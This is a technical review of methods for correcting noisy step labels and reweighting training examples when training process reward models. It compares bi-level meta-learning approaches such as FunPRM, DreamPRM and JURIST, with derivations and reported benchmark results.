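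Keeping labels between 0 and 1 can stop some entries in a label table from updating. *FunPRM* clips the sum of the Monte Carlo label and its correction. Once the sum is outside the range, small changes to the correction no longer affect the label, so the meta-gradient is zero. A label that starts at 0 and receives one downward update can get stuck there, even if all later evidence would raise it. Clipping the stored value itself or using a sigmoid would avoid this, although a sigmoid responds slowly near 0 and 1.

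Using the model's own prediction as a second source also works differently. Mao and colleagues round the prediction to a single class. If a PRM's raw score $f$ served as the second target, the error $f - p$ would be exactly zero at the moment of the calculation, and so would the meta-gradient of its weight. The method would then never trust the prediction. Rounding a score of 0.6 up to 1 solves the technical problem, but it only makes sense if the PRM should judge correctness rather than estimate the chance of success. The mixture that Wu and colleagues use has a related property. If the target is $\lambda \hat y + (1-\lambda) f$, the error is

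$$f - \big(\lambda \hat y + (1-\lambda) f\big) = \lambda\,(f - \hat y)$$

so mixing in the current score merely reduces the weight of the given label. Only the stored label from earlier in training can pull the score in a new direction.

The noise also differs. Taraday and Baskin assume that, for every true class, the most common noisy label is the correct one. Hard Monte Carlo labels can violate this assumption for wrong steps that the policy model often repairs. Errors in step labels also depend heavily on the problem and on what is difficult for the policy model, whereas uniform and flipped noise don't depend on the example's content. Clothing1M is probably the closer comparison, and the improvements over earlier methods there were 0.3 to 2.1 points, far smaller than those at high artificial noise.

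The clean set in *FunPRM* contains only finished programs, while the noisy labels to be corrected are for partial ones. Image datasets don't have this mismatch, because their clean and noisy examples are both images. A teacher trained directly on the clean set would be an outcome reward model (ORM). Corrupting some outcomes and training the gate to detect them would teach it to recognize false test results, which are not the errors found in Monte Carlo labels. EBOMLC has a similar problem, because its correction network would be trained on finished programs and then have to correct labels for partial ones. Its mixed loss also can't be used with a label table, which has no entries for clean examples.

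Of these designs, only the table has been tried on PRMs. The papers on the other designs use images, and Zheng and colleagues also use text classification. When *FunPRM* appeared in early 2026, Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier work that corrected labels for a PRM. Of the untried designs, the decoupled method seems to need the least compute to try. A PRM starts from a language model that has already learned its features without step labels, so a developer could save those features once, correct the labels by least squares, and train the PRM once on the corrected labels.

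## Reweighting training examples instead of changing their labels

A developer can also leave noisy labels unchanged and adjust how much each example counts in training. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, so a weight of 0 removes the example, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 counts it twice. In meta-reweighting, the upper level learns these weights from the clean set, as it learns labels in *FunPRM*. The San Diego group tested reweighting on PRMs in two earlier papers, and it has had more testing there than label correction has.

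### Learning weights from a clean set

Older methods set the weights by a fixed rule, without a clean set. When labels are noisy, the usual rule favours examples with a low loss, because a high loss often means a wrong label. When some classes are rare, the usual rule favours examples with a high loss, because those tend to come from the rare classes. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, pointed out that the two rules contradict each other on data with both problems. They argued that a small clean set is necessary to settle which examples help. Their lower level minimizes a weighted loss,

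$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and their upper level chooses the weights that give $\theta^*(w)$ the lowest loss on the clean set.

One-step unrolling makes this affordable, as it does for labels. The trial step is

$$\hat\theta = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta)$$

Raising $w_i$ by a small amount $\Delta$ moves $\hat\theta$ by $-\eta\Delta\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta)$, so the chain rule gives

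$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta)^\top v$$

where $v$ is again the gradient of the clean-set loss. A weight therefore rises when a step that lowers the example's own loss also lowers the clean-set loss. For squared error, $\nabla_\theta \ell_i = 2(f_i - y_i)\nabla_\theta f_i$, with $f_i$ as the PRM's score. At a current weight of 1, the result is the meta-gradient of the label multiplied by $y_i - f_i$.

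Ren and colleagues compute weights for each batch, starting from zero. They use the same procedure as Mao and colleagues, but with one weight per example instead of two. An example gets zero weight if training on it would raise the clean-set loss. The weights sum to one, which makes the upper-level learning rate irrelevant. Ren and colleagues estimate that this takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

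The two first steps about the pens form a small batch. The wrong step has the label 0.25, the correct one has 0.875, and the PRM scores both 0.5 because it does not yet distinguish them. Suppose the clean set contains one finished solution with the same feature and the outcome 1. Then $v = 2 \times (0.5 - 1) = -1$. The gradient of the wrong step is $2 \times (0.5 - 0.25) = 0.5$, which has the opposite sign to $v$, so that step gets the weight 0. The gradient of the correct step is $-0.75$, which has the same sign as $v$, so that step gets all the weight. If the outcome is 0, $v$ is 1 and the weights swap. Label correction moved both labels in the same direction, whereas reweighting gives all the weight to the step whose label already lies in that direction from the PRM's score, whether or not that label is the accurate one.

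*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaced the temporary weights with a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The network takes an example's current loss and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. It pools the meta-gradients of examples with similar losses, much as a correction network pools those of examples with similar features. Its weights changed more smoothly during training than those in Ren and colleagues' method. It also learned the fixed rules without being given them. The weight fell as the loss rose on images with noisy labels, and grew with the loss on images with rare classes. On Clothing1M, the shop photographs with real labelling errors, the weight first grew and then fell as the loss rose, which favours hard examples but not the hardest.

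Zhang and colleagues find in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* that weights may stop separating good labels from bad ones late in training. This finding applies to a simplified form of both methods.

### A weight as a change of label

Weights and labels both affect the PRM only through the lower-level gradient, so any weight translates into a label. With squared error, an example with score $f$, label $y$ and weight $w$ contributes the gradient $2w(f-y)\nabla_\theta f$. An example with weight 1 and some other label $\tilde y$ contributes $2(f-\tilde y)\nabla_\theta f$. The two are equal when

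$$\tilde y = f - w\,(f - y)$$

The same formula holds for cross-entropy, whose gradient is also proportional to $f - y$. As $w$ grows from zero, the equivalent label starts at the PRM's own score, passes through the given label at $w = 1$ and continues in the same direction. For a score of 0.5 and a label of 0.25, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a feature of 1, one training step gives:

| Weight | Equivalent label | Score after one step |
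|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| −2 (not allowed) | 1 | 0.6 |

A weight of zero or more cannot raise the PRM's score for a step labeled 0. If the step is correct and the policy model merely failed to finish the solution, the label should be 1. The best available weight is then 0, which stops the PRM from learning the error but does not teach it the right value. Ren and colleagues exclude negative weights because minimizing a negative loss tends to make training unstable. A negative weight pushes the score away from the label, and the push grows as the score moves further away, so the score has no point at which to settle.

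The formula also explains why weights change slowly for examples that the PRM already fits. If $f = y$, the equivalent label is $y$ for every weight, and the weight's meta-gradient is zero. Once a PRM has memorized a wrong label, changing the example's weight therefore has no immediate effect, but changing the label does. In the first worked example of label correction, where the clean outcome was 1, the label's meta-gradient was $-0.22$ and one update raised the label from 0.25 to 0.47. The weight's meta-gradient is $(0.25 - 0.5) \times (-0.22) = 0.055$, so an update with the same step size lowers the weight from 1 to 0.945, which is equivalent to raising the label to only 0.264.

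The equivalence holds for a single step, because the score changes afterward. With a fixed weight of 2, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.4, where the equivalent label is no longer 0 but 0.1. If training continues and no other example interferes, the score settles at 0.25, as it would with any positive weight that allows stable training. A fixed weight changes the final PRM only when examples compete. If the PRM cannot distinguish the two steps about the pens, for instance, it ends up scoring both

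$$\frac{0.25\,w_1 + 0.875\,w_2}{w_1 + w_2}$$

which lies between 0.25 and 0.875 for all non-negative weights that are not both zero. Label correction has no such limit and could take the score anywhere from 0 to 1.

### Evidence from image classification

Ren and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels changed at random and a clean set of 1,000 images. Accuracy rose from 68.0% without weights to 86.9% with learned weights, but random weights, drawn afresh without using the clean set, reached 86.1%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 50.7% without weights, 58.0% with random weights and 61.3% with learned weights. Ren and colleagues suspect that random weights make it harder for a network to memorize noise. Random weights helped much less with a second kind of noise, in which all the wrong labels were the same class. They reached 69.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.7% for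 learned weights.

Comparing reweighting with unweighted training can exaggerate the clean set's contribution. Random weights would be a useful control, but none of the San Diego group's papers on reweighting reports one.

The method needed few clean examples. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 images were relabelled as one class, accuracy with 15 clean images was only about 2 percentage points below the best result, and using more than 100 brought no further improvement. Ren and colleagues concluded that the clean set acts more as a regularizer than as a source of data.

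Shu and colleagues compared weights with a form of correction. Their baselines included the simpler method based on class confusions, which adjusts the loss to match the estimated errors. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Noise | CIFAR-10, learned weights | CIFAR-10, class confusions | CIFAR-100, learned weights | CIFAR-100, class confusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
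| Uniform, 40% | 89.3 | 88.3 | 67.7 | 61.3 |
| Uniform, 60% | 84.1 | 83.5 | 58.8 | 50.8 |
| Flipped, 20% | 90.3 | 89.7 | 64.2 | 63.1 |
| Flipped, 40% | 87.5 | 88.9 | 58.6 | 62.2 |

Reweighting does better than label correction in every row except the last. With flipped noise, the wrong labels for each class fall on just two other classes, so a wrong label is still strong evidence about the right one. Correction can use that evidence, while reweighting can only discard the example, which at 40% noise means losing a lot of training data. Uniform noise has no such pattern for correction to use. Errors in step labels do have patterns, but they are more complex than a table of class confusions.

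### One weight per dataset

In *DreamPRM*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) brought meta-reweighting to PRMs for questions that combine text and images. They trained a 2-billion-parameter PRM with Monte Carlo labels on about 1,000 examples from each of 15 datasets, covering science, charts, geometry and common sense. The upper level learns one weight for each dataset, starting from 1, so it adjusts only 15 numbers.

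The clean set consists of about 1,000 examples from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. As in *FunPRM*, only the final answers are known to be right or wrong, but Cao and colleagues use the scores of all the steps. They add up the log-odds of the step scores $p_1, \dots, p_T$,

$$A = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

and convert the sum back to a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$. The upper-level loss is the squared difference between $\sigma(A)$ and the outcome, 0 or 1. For step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the odds are 9, 9 and 0.67. Their product is 54, which gives a probability of 0.98. One doubtful step barely lowers the result, unlike with the minimum. Since every step's log-odds enter the sum equally, the outcome also pushes all the steps equally hard, including the correct steps of a failed solution.

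For evaluation, an 8-billion-parameter policy model wrote eight solutions to each question and the PRM selected one. Accuracy, in percent, on five benchmarks was:

| Benchmark | Policy model alone | ORM | Unweighted PRM | DreamPRM | Gain over unweighted PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 51.7 | 56.9 | 54.2 | 57.4 | 3.2 |
| MathVista | 65.4 | 65.3 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 1.7 |
| MathVision | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 22.1 | 1.5 |
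| MM-Vet | 55.9 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 61.4 | 2.5 |
| MMStar | 58.9 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 1.5 |

The gains are all positive and average 2.1 points, which is stronger evidence than the single extra problem that label correction solved on LiveCodeBench. They are still modest compared with the variation between PRMs. An ablation without bi-level training should yield roughly the same PRM as the unweighted baseline, but they differ by 0.7 to 2.3 points, with neither consistently ahead. Replacing the loss on the combined score with an ordinary loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.8 points, so the design of the upper-level loss seems to matter about as much as the weights.

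The final weights ranged from 0.55 for AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, to 1.49 for M3CoT, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. Cao and colleagues give an example of an AI2D question, about the life cycle of a flea, that a model can answer without using the picture. This suggests that the weights reflected how useful the questions were as well as errors in the labels. Translated into label changes, a weight of 0.55 moves a label of 0.25 to 0.36 when the PRM's score is 0.5, and a weight of 1.49 moves it to 0.13. The change applies to accurate and inaccurate labels alike, because all the labels in a dataset share one weight.

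### One weight per solution

*DreamPRM-1.5* (Cao and Xie, 2025) then gave each training example its own weight. An example is a whole solution, so its weight multiplies the losses of all its steps. If nine step labels are right and one is wrong, the upper level can only scale all ten losses up or down together.

The experiments used two designs. The first is a table that stores one weight per solution, trained on about 10,000 solutions. The second is a small network that computes the weight from the PRM's internal state, trained on 100,000 solutions. The best network has 41 parameters. With ten hidden units, it can take only two numbers as input, so it has very little information for recognizing particular errors.

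The PRM has 1 billion parameters and scores a step by the probability of a "+" token. The upper-level loss compares the mean step score with the outcome. In the main test, the PRM chose among eight answers by GPT-5-mini to each of the 900 questions in MMMU's validation set:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 80.0 |
| Majority vote | 81.4 |
| PRM, no data selection | 79.1 |
| PRM, data selected by fixed rules | 80.2 |
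| PRM, one weight per dataset (*DreamPRM*) | 81.2 |
| PRM, one weight per solution, from a network | 83.6 |
| PRM, one weight per solution, from a table | 84.6 |

The table design answers about 50 more questions correctly than the PRM without selection. This gap is unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be chosen, because two equally good PRMs would rarely differ by 50 correct answers, even if their outcomes differed on 300 questions. Variation between training runs could still explain the gap, since the comparison includes no repeated runs.

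Cao and Xie also tested both designs with three other policy models on five benchmarks. Selecting answers with the PRM raised average accuracy by 2.3 to 4.2 points over a single answer. On R-Bench-V, a test of visual reasoning, the score rose from 27.9% to 31.3% with the network and 30.8% with the table. These tests did not include an unweighted PRM, so they measure the gain from the whole system rather than from the weights alone.

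#### Instability and its remedies

A plain version of the method often diverged or oscillated. Cao and Xie attribute this to a mismatch in speed between the two levels and describe three remedies:

- **Cold start.** The PRM first trains normally on 20,000 solutions, so that it reliably produces "+" and "−" before any weight changes. Without this stage, accuracy fell by 1.6 points for the table and 1.7 for the network.
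- **Bounded weights.** All weights stay between 0 and 2. The table cuts off values outside the range, and the network uses a scaled sigmoid.
- **Time-scale matching.** Cao and Xie tried several training-set sizes and network sizes and kept those at which both levels improved together.

For the last of these, they split the MMMU validation set, using half as the clean set and half for testing. They also ran what they call a sanity check, in which the test half itself served as the clean set:

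| Training solutions | Table, accuracy (%) | Table, test data as clean set (%) | Network, accuracy (%) | Network, test data as clean set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 88.7 | 80.9 | 89.1 |
| 10,000 | 83.8 | 88.7 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| 100,000 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.6 | 85.0 |

The weight table did worse with 100,000 solutions than with 10,000 because each entry got too few updates, which can also happen in a large label table. Each run had 50,000 iterations. At a batch size of one, each entry would get an average of 50 updates with 1,000 solutions, five with 10,000 and half an update with 100,000, and these averages grow in proportion to the batch size. With 1,000 solutions, the weights settled before the PRM had learned much, and the training loss kept oscillating. With 100,000, the weights hardly moved from their starting value of 1.

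A PRM trained with the nearly unchanged weights scored 81.2%, about 2 points above the 79.1% of the PRM without data selection. Some of the advantage in the main table may therefore come from parts of the recipe other than the reweighting. This comparison is rough because the 81.2% covers only half of the questions.

With 100,000 solutions, the network avoided the problem because every batch updates the same 41 parameters. It gave examples large weights early in training, then reduced them toward zero as the clean-set loss fell. Cao and Xie compare this pattern to a schedule for the loss. The optimizer, a variant of Adam, would cancel much of the effect of a slow decrease shared by all examples, so differences in weight between examples probably mattered more.

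#### Using test data as the clean set

In the sanity check, the weights are tuned on the test answers, so they pass information about those answers to the PRM. Cao and Xie see no direct leakage, because the PRM still trains only on the training data and the test answers affect it only through the weights. The resulting accuracy estimates how much the weights could achieve with ideal guidance, not how well the PRM would do on new questions. With up to 10,000 solutions, both designs came close to the best possible choice among the candidates.

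Cao and Xie attribute the remaining gap in ordinary training to differences between the clean set and the test questions. These differences may partly explain the gap in the main experiment, but in the tuning experiment both halves come from the same benchmark, and the table still scores 4.9 points lower with the proper clean half than with the test half. If the split was random, overfitting to individual questions explains this better, because the table has one weight for each of 10,000 solutions and the clean set has only 450 questions.

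#### Keeping the clean set apart from the test

For the main experiment, Cao and Xie drew the clean set from MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark built from MMMU questions, so it could overlap with the 900 test questions. They state that they used the four-option version and excluded its validation split to avoid overlap, which left about 1,200 data points. They also describe filters that remove exact, partial and close textual matches, but they applied those to the PRM's training data, so keeping the clean set separate from the test questions depends on the excluded split.

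Some milder contamination remains because Cao and Xie chose the training-set sizes using halves of the MMMU validation set, and the headline scores of 84.6 and 83.6 come from the same 900 questions. The resulting bias is probably small because they had so few settings to choose from.

### Weighting the training data of a judge

*JURIST* applies meta-reweighting to a judge, not a PRM. The judge reads a programming problem and two candidate programs, writes out its reasoning and picks one of the programs. With four candidates, it compares all six pairs, and the program it picks most often wins. Qin and colleagues use reweighting because the training problems are older and easier than the test problems, and because weaker models wrote the training programs. The clean set contains newer problems and programs by stronger models. Unit tests determine the correct choice in both the training data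 and the clean set, so the reweighting is not meant to compensate for noisy labels.

Their analysis separates the meta-gradient of a weight into two factors. Let $m_i$ be a margin that grows as the judge leans toward the correct choice on example $i$, and let $P$ be the diagonal matrix of Adam's step sizes. Then

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}}{\partial w_i} = \eta\; \psi_i\; \big\langle \nabla_\theta m_i,\, -P v \big\rangle$$

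The factor $\psi_i \ge 0$ is the learning signal, which measures how strongly the training loss still pushes the model to fit the example. The inner product is the alignment, which is positive if improving on this example also lowers the clean-set loss. Its sign determines whether the example's weight rises or falls, and the learning signal scales how fast the weight changes.

The reinforcement-learning method used to train the main judge has a learning signal of approximately $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the judge chooses correctly. The signal is 0.5 when $p_i$ is 0.5, 0.3 when $p_i$ is 0.9, and 0 when $p_i$ is 1. Easy problems therefore have little influence on their own weights. Midway through training, the update raised the weights of 62% of medium problems and 60% of hard ones, but only 45% of easy ones.

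The same split applies to a PRM with hard labels and a cross-entropy loss, but the learning signal is then one minus the probability the PRM assigns to the given label. If the PRM is 95% sure that a step is correct and the label marks it as wrong, the signal is 0.95. Noisy labels thus produce some of the strongest learning signals, and only the alignment can make the update work against them. In *JURIST*, by contrast, a strong signal usually means a problem the judge can still learn from.

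The main comparison covers 131 LiveCodeBench problems and uses one weight for each of six groups, defined by contest site and difficulty. The scores are means and standard deviations over ten random seeds:

| Training of the judge | All problems (%) | Hard problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data with learned weights | 84.73 ± 0.80 | 71.64 ± 1.11 |
| Training data without weights | 83.36 ± 1.29 | 69.02 ± 2.25 |
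| Training data and clean set pooled | 82.82 ± 0.83 | 67.70 ± 1.90 |
| Training data cut to match the clean set's mix of groups | 82.21 ± 1.44 | 66.88 ± 2.42 |
| Clean set only | 82.14 ± 1.73 | 66.72 ± 3.00 |

Learned weights add 1.37 points over unweighted training (p = 0.027), a difference of just under two problems. The pooled row is the control mentioned earlier, in which the judge had the same data but did worse.

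However, the ten seeds vary only the judge's sampling at evaluation, not its training. The p-value therefore supports the claim that one trained judge is better than another on these problems and candidates, but it does not show that retraining the judges would produce the same ranking.

Weighting examples individually did not improve on using one weight per group. Over five seeds, the judge scored 83.21 without weights, 83.97 with a table of individual weights, 84.27 with a network that takes the loss as input, and 84.43 with one weight per group. In *DreamPRM-1.5*, however, individual weights beat dataset weights by up to 3.4 points. The clean set in *JURIST* is small, which may favour learning fewer weights. Learning the weights did seem to help, since fixed weights that favoured small groups averaged 56.5% across four policy models, compared with 58.0% for learned ones.

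Training took 15.96 hours with the upper level and 13.26 hours without it, an increase of 20%. This is far below Ren and colleagues' estimate of three times the training time, because the judge spends much of its training writing sample judgments, and the upper level does not make that step longer. A PRM only scores existing text during training, so the upper level would probably increase its training time by a larger percentage.

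### When corrected labels could do more

Reweighting should be enough when the training data contain some accurate labels for every kind of step and the task is to find them. It also suits data that are correctly labelled but too easy or too far from the intended use. Label correction is poorly suited to discounting such data, because a corrected label removes an example's influence only if it keeps matching the PRM's score as that score changes. The gains in *DreamPRM* and *JURIST* may come largely from discounting such data, so they are weak evidence that reweighting handles wrong labels well.

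Neither method helps much when sampling error is the only source of label noise. If the policy model has an even chance of success from many similar partial solutions, some labels are too high and others too low, but their average is close to 0.5. A PRM that represents these partial solutions alike learns that average without either method.

Correcting labels can help more than reweighting when similar steps share the same label error. In the earlier example of twenty correct main functions, every label is 0.25 because the policy model keeps writing one helper incorrectly. If those are the only relevant examples, no set of non-negative weights can teach the PRM a score above 0.25. If all the weights are zero, the score depends on what the PRM learned from other programs. Correction could raise the labels to 1, making the twenty functions useful training data. However, such errors are most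 likely on hard problems, where accurate replacement labels are also hardest to find.

The greater freedom of changing labels makes mistakes more harmful. If the clean set pushes an accurate label of 0.875 downward, enough updates can take it to 0 and train the PRM to score a good step as a bad one. Lowering the label's weight can at most remove it from training, although raising the weight of a wrong label can still amplify its effect. Reweighting is therefore safer when the clean set is small or only loosely related to the training steps.

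No published study appears to compare the two methods on the same PRM dataset. A fair comparison would train two PRMs from the same Monte Carlo labels and the same clean set, one with a learned weight for each step and the other with a learned correction to each step's label. Per-step weights would be the closest counterpart to a label table, but none of the papers on reweighting uses them. If the argument about shared errors is right, the two PRMs should differ most on correct steps in problems that the policy model rarely solves.

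## What clean final outcomes can say about a step

*DreamPRM-Code* and *FunPRM* both assume that step labels are better if they help a PRM predict final outcomes. This assumption can fail because a program's test result may be weak evidence about any one of its functions, and a PRM trained on false step labels can still learn to predict test results.

### Two targets for a step label

A step label can estimate the success chance, the probability that a given policy model finishes correctly from the partial solution. It can also record correctness, whether the steps so far are free of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues use both in *FunPRM*. They define the PRM's score as the likelihood that the solution will end correctly, but they prompt the PRM to answer "−" if it detects any error in the code so far.

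Each of the twenty correct main functions depends on an interval-merging helper that the policy model usually gets wrong. When a finished program fails its tests, the outcome of 0 is accurate because the program is broken, but the main function is still correct, so its correctness label should be 1. The main function's chance of success is 0.25 with the model that runs the rollouts, and would be 0.95 with a model that gets the helper right 19 times out of 20. *FunPRM*'s labels estimate this chance with Qwen3-Coder, although the finished PRM ranks programs from five policy models.

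A final outcome is a single sample from the success rate of the model that wrote the rest of the program. For one partial program, it adds little to a label estimated from eight rollouts. If the model that generated the rollouts also wrote the rest of the program, and its success rate is 50%, a ninth sample lowers the standard error from 0.177 to 0.167. Outcomes can noticeably improve these labels only if evidence is pooled across similar programs, which a PRM already does when it trains on Monte Carlo labels.

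A pass is stronger evidence that a step is correct than a failure is that it is wrong. Suppose a program has three functions, each correct with probability 0.8 independently of the others, and it passes only if all three are correct. A pass then proves the main function correct, while a failure only lowers the probability that it is correct from 0.80 to 0.59. In a ten-step solution whose steps are each correct with probability 0.95, a failure lowers the probability for any one step only to 0.88. The clean-set loss does not account for this difference. For errors of equal size, a failed program lowers the labels of similar partial programs as much as a passing one raises them.

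### Useful labels that are not true

Research on compressing datasets shows how much useful labels can differ from true ones. *Flexible Dataset Distillation* (Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales, 2020) learns labels for a small set of images so that a new classifier trained on them does well on a large, correctly labelled dataset. One version of the method differentiates through a single training step, as *FunPRM* does. For a one-layer model, the learned labels follow the same update rule as step labels.

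One experiment trained a classifier on 500 images of English letters and tested it on handwritten digits. The letters had learned digit labels, which cannot be true because an "X" is not any digit, yet the classifier recognized 86.0% of the digits. A classifier trained on letters with their ordinary labels performed at chance, about 10%.

Learned labels also did better than true labels when both were available. With 100 images of digits, Bohdal and colleagues reached 87.3% accuracy with learned labels and 82.1% with true labels. With 100 images from CIFAR-10, the figures were 38.3% and 25.8%. The upper level of the optimization replaces a true label with a false one when training on the false one gives better results on the clean set.

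PRM training differs in ways that should limit this. Bohdal and colleagues started from uninformative labels and used tens of thousands of clean examples to learn at most 500 labels, while step labels in PRM training start from Monte Carlo estimates and usually outnumber the clean outcomes. The experiments therefore show that the objective permits false labels, but they don't show that the labels in *FunPRM* became false.

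### The exact optimum leaves out the partial solutions

The objective in *DreamPRM-Code* lets every label take any value between 0 and 1 and assumes that the PRM trains to convergence. A short derivation, which neither PRM paper discusses, shows where this leads:

1. Choose any parameters $\theta'$ for the PRM.
2. Set the label of every partial solution to this PRM's own score, $y_i = f_{\theta'}(s_i)$. These are valid labels, because scores also lie between 0 and 1.
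3. On these labels, $\theta'$ has a squared error of zero, so it minimizes the lower-level loss. With cross-entropy the loss is not zero, but no other parameters can make it lower.
4. The upper level can therefore reach any parameters by choosing suitable labels, including the parameters that fit the clean set best.

Let $S(Y)$ be the set of all parameters that minimize the lower-level loss for the labels $Y$. If the upper level may also choose the best member of that set, then

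$$\min_{Y}\; \min_{\theta \in S(Y)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training of an ORM on finished solutions and their outcomes. It no longer includes the partial solutions or their rollouts. The corresponding step labels are the scores this ORM gives to unfinished programs, which it never trained on. If several ORMs fit the clean set equally well, the objective has the same value for all of them, even if one scores a main function 0.9 and another scores it 0.1.

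Choosing the best of several tied minimizers is known as the optimistic solution. In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) point out that the usual algorithms do not search for it. Ties are normal for large models, because many parameter settings fit the same training labels but make different predictions on other inputs. Which of the tied settings an algorithm reaches depends on its starting point and its updates.

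Any contribution from the partial solutions must therefore come from the Monte Carlo starting values, early stopping, or limits on how the labels can change. Vicol and colleagues proved that the upper level ends at the optimum nearest to its starting values if both losses are quadratic, the model retrains from zero after every upper-level update, and the gradients are exact. For label correction, this means that the method ends at the labels with the smallest sum of squared changes from the Monte Carlo labels, among all those that fit the outcomes as well as possible. The choice between equally good fits in this case depends entirely on the Monte Carlo labels.

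In practice, training stops far from the optimum. *FunPRM* takes one lower-level step at a time, and each label may get only a few dozen updates, so the labels end up somewhere between the Monte Carlo estimates and the scores of an ORM. That may be a good compromise, and noisy data can help in related methods: the *JURIST* judge trained on the clean set alone did worse than the one with learned weights. But the learning rate and the number of updates determine how much the outcomes count, and the clean-set loss can't be used to choose them, because it generally keeps falling as the PRM approaches the ORM.

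A penalty on the distance from the Monte Carlo labels, such as $\lambda \sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2$, would make the compromise explicit. Weight decay on *FunPRM*'s stored corrections would have this effect. Zhang and colleagues report a weight decay of 0.001 but do not say whether it applies to the corrections.

There is little sign so far that *FunPRM* gains much over an ORM, since its version without function steps solved only one problem fewer.

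#### A good PRM does not prove that its final labels are good

Most methods train the model and its labels together instead of retraining the model from scratch each time the labels change. Vicol and colleagues found that a model trained this way can retain information that the final labels do not contain. In one test, two artificial data points, one per class, moved during training while a small network learned to separate two concentric rings. The points traced the boundary between the rings, and the network retained information from the whole path. A network trained from scratch on the points' final positions separated the rings poorly.

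The effect was just as strong on handwritten digits. With a single learned image and its learned label, the jointly trained model reached 90.8% accuracy. Retraining on the final version of that image and label gave 12.9%, close to chance.

*DreamPRM-Code* and *FunPRM* also train the PRM and the labels together, and neither reports training a new PRM on the final labels. The effect should be weaker with thousands of step labels that change slowly and stay between 0 and 1. But information about the outcomes can evidently reach a model without appearing in its final training data. In *DreamPRM-1.5*, tuning only the example weights on test answers raised test accuracy sharply. Training a new PRM on the corrected labels would show how much of the benefit comes from the labels themselves.

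### Label errors that outcomes cannot correct

Linear regression makes it possible to derive which label errors the clean set can correct. Take a linear PRM with the least-squares solution given earlier, where $\Phi$ holds the features of the partial solutions, and let $C$ hold those of the finished ones. After full training on the labels $Y$, the scores of the $m$ finished solutions are $AY$, where

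$$A = C\,(\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\,\Phi^\top$$

With outcomes $o$ and a mean squared error, the gradient of the clean-set loss with respect to the labels is

$$\frac{2}{m}\,A^\top (AY - o)$$

Suppose the labels contain an error $e$ that leaves all scores of finished solutions unchanged, so $Ae = 0$. Every update has the form $A^\top v$ for some vector $v$, and $e^\top A^\top v = (Ae)^\top v = 0$. The updates are therefore all perpendicular to the error and never reduce it, although clipping labels to the range 0 to 1 can make an update no longer perpendicular. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same update to correct image labels, so its method has the same limit on any fixed split of the data.

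Some uncorrected label errors don't harm the PRM. Suppose the PRM represents four main functions identically, each has a success chance of 0.5, and their labels are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. The upper level can only move all four labels together, so the labels of 0.25 and 0.75 stay wrong, but the PRM still learns the correct average of 0.5. In general, if label errors are independent and equally large on average, the share of the squared error that affects the PRM is the number of features divided by the number of labels, or 1% with 100 features and 10,000 labels.

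This complicates direct tests of corrected labels. Comparing the corrected labels with estimates from 256 rollouts could show almost no improvement in the labels even if the PRM had become much better. The test should therefore also compare the PRM's scores with those estimates.

Other label errors change the PRM without changing its scores on the clean set. Suppose one feature occurs in all programs and another only in some unfinished ones, such as a call to a function that does not exist yet. Partial program $a$ has the features $(1, 0)$, partial program $b$ has $(1, 1)$, and the finished programs have $(1, 0)$. A fully trained PRM's score for the finished programs equals the label of $a$, whatever the label of $b$ is. If $b$ is a correct main function with the label 0.25, the label therefore stays at 0.25, and the PRM learns to give such functions low scores. One-step unrolling would change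 the label of $b$, because $b$ shares a feature with the finished programs. But it would do so only while the PRM scores the finished programs incorrectly, and the direction of the change would not depend on whether $b$ is correct.

A PRM with millions of trainable parameters can fit almost any label error, so few errors are harmless in the way those of the four main functions are. The number of outcomes still limits what the upper level can correct. In the linear case, the upper level can move the labels in at most as many independent directions as there are finished solutions. If every program had three functions, each would supply two step labels and one outcome, so at least half of the possible directions of error would be uncorrectable.

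### Tests, coverage and shared features

Label correction also depends on reliable tests. Occasional random test errors still leave partial programs in the right order on average. Systematic errors do more damage, for example when the test inputs are too small to expose slow programs.

The clean set should also resemble the programs that the PRM will later rank. A main function that often led to failure when a weak model wrote the helpers may be a good start for a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues used three models from different organizations to write the training programs, to expose the PRM to varied coding styles. This helps the PRM handle differences in style, but the outcomes still reflect those three models' abilities on older problems.

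Finally, the PRM has to represent partial and finished programs similarly enough for outcomes to affect the right step labels. This is plausible, since every finished program begins with its own partial programs. An easy check is to test whether a partial program's output gradient overlaps more with the gradients of finished programs that share its strengths or faults than with those of unrelated finished programs. Neither PRM paper reports this measurement.

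#### Why mathematics is harder

Answer checking passes solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues point out. This is a problem if the labels should record whether a step is correct, but not if they should record the chance of success, since success only means reaching the right answer.

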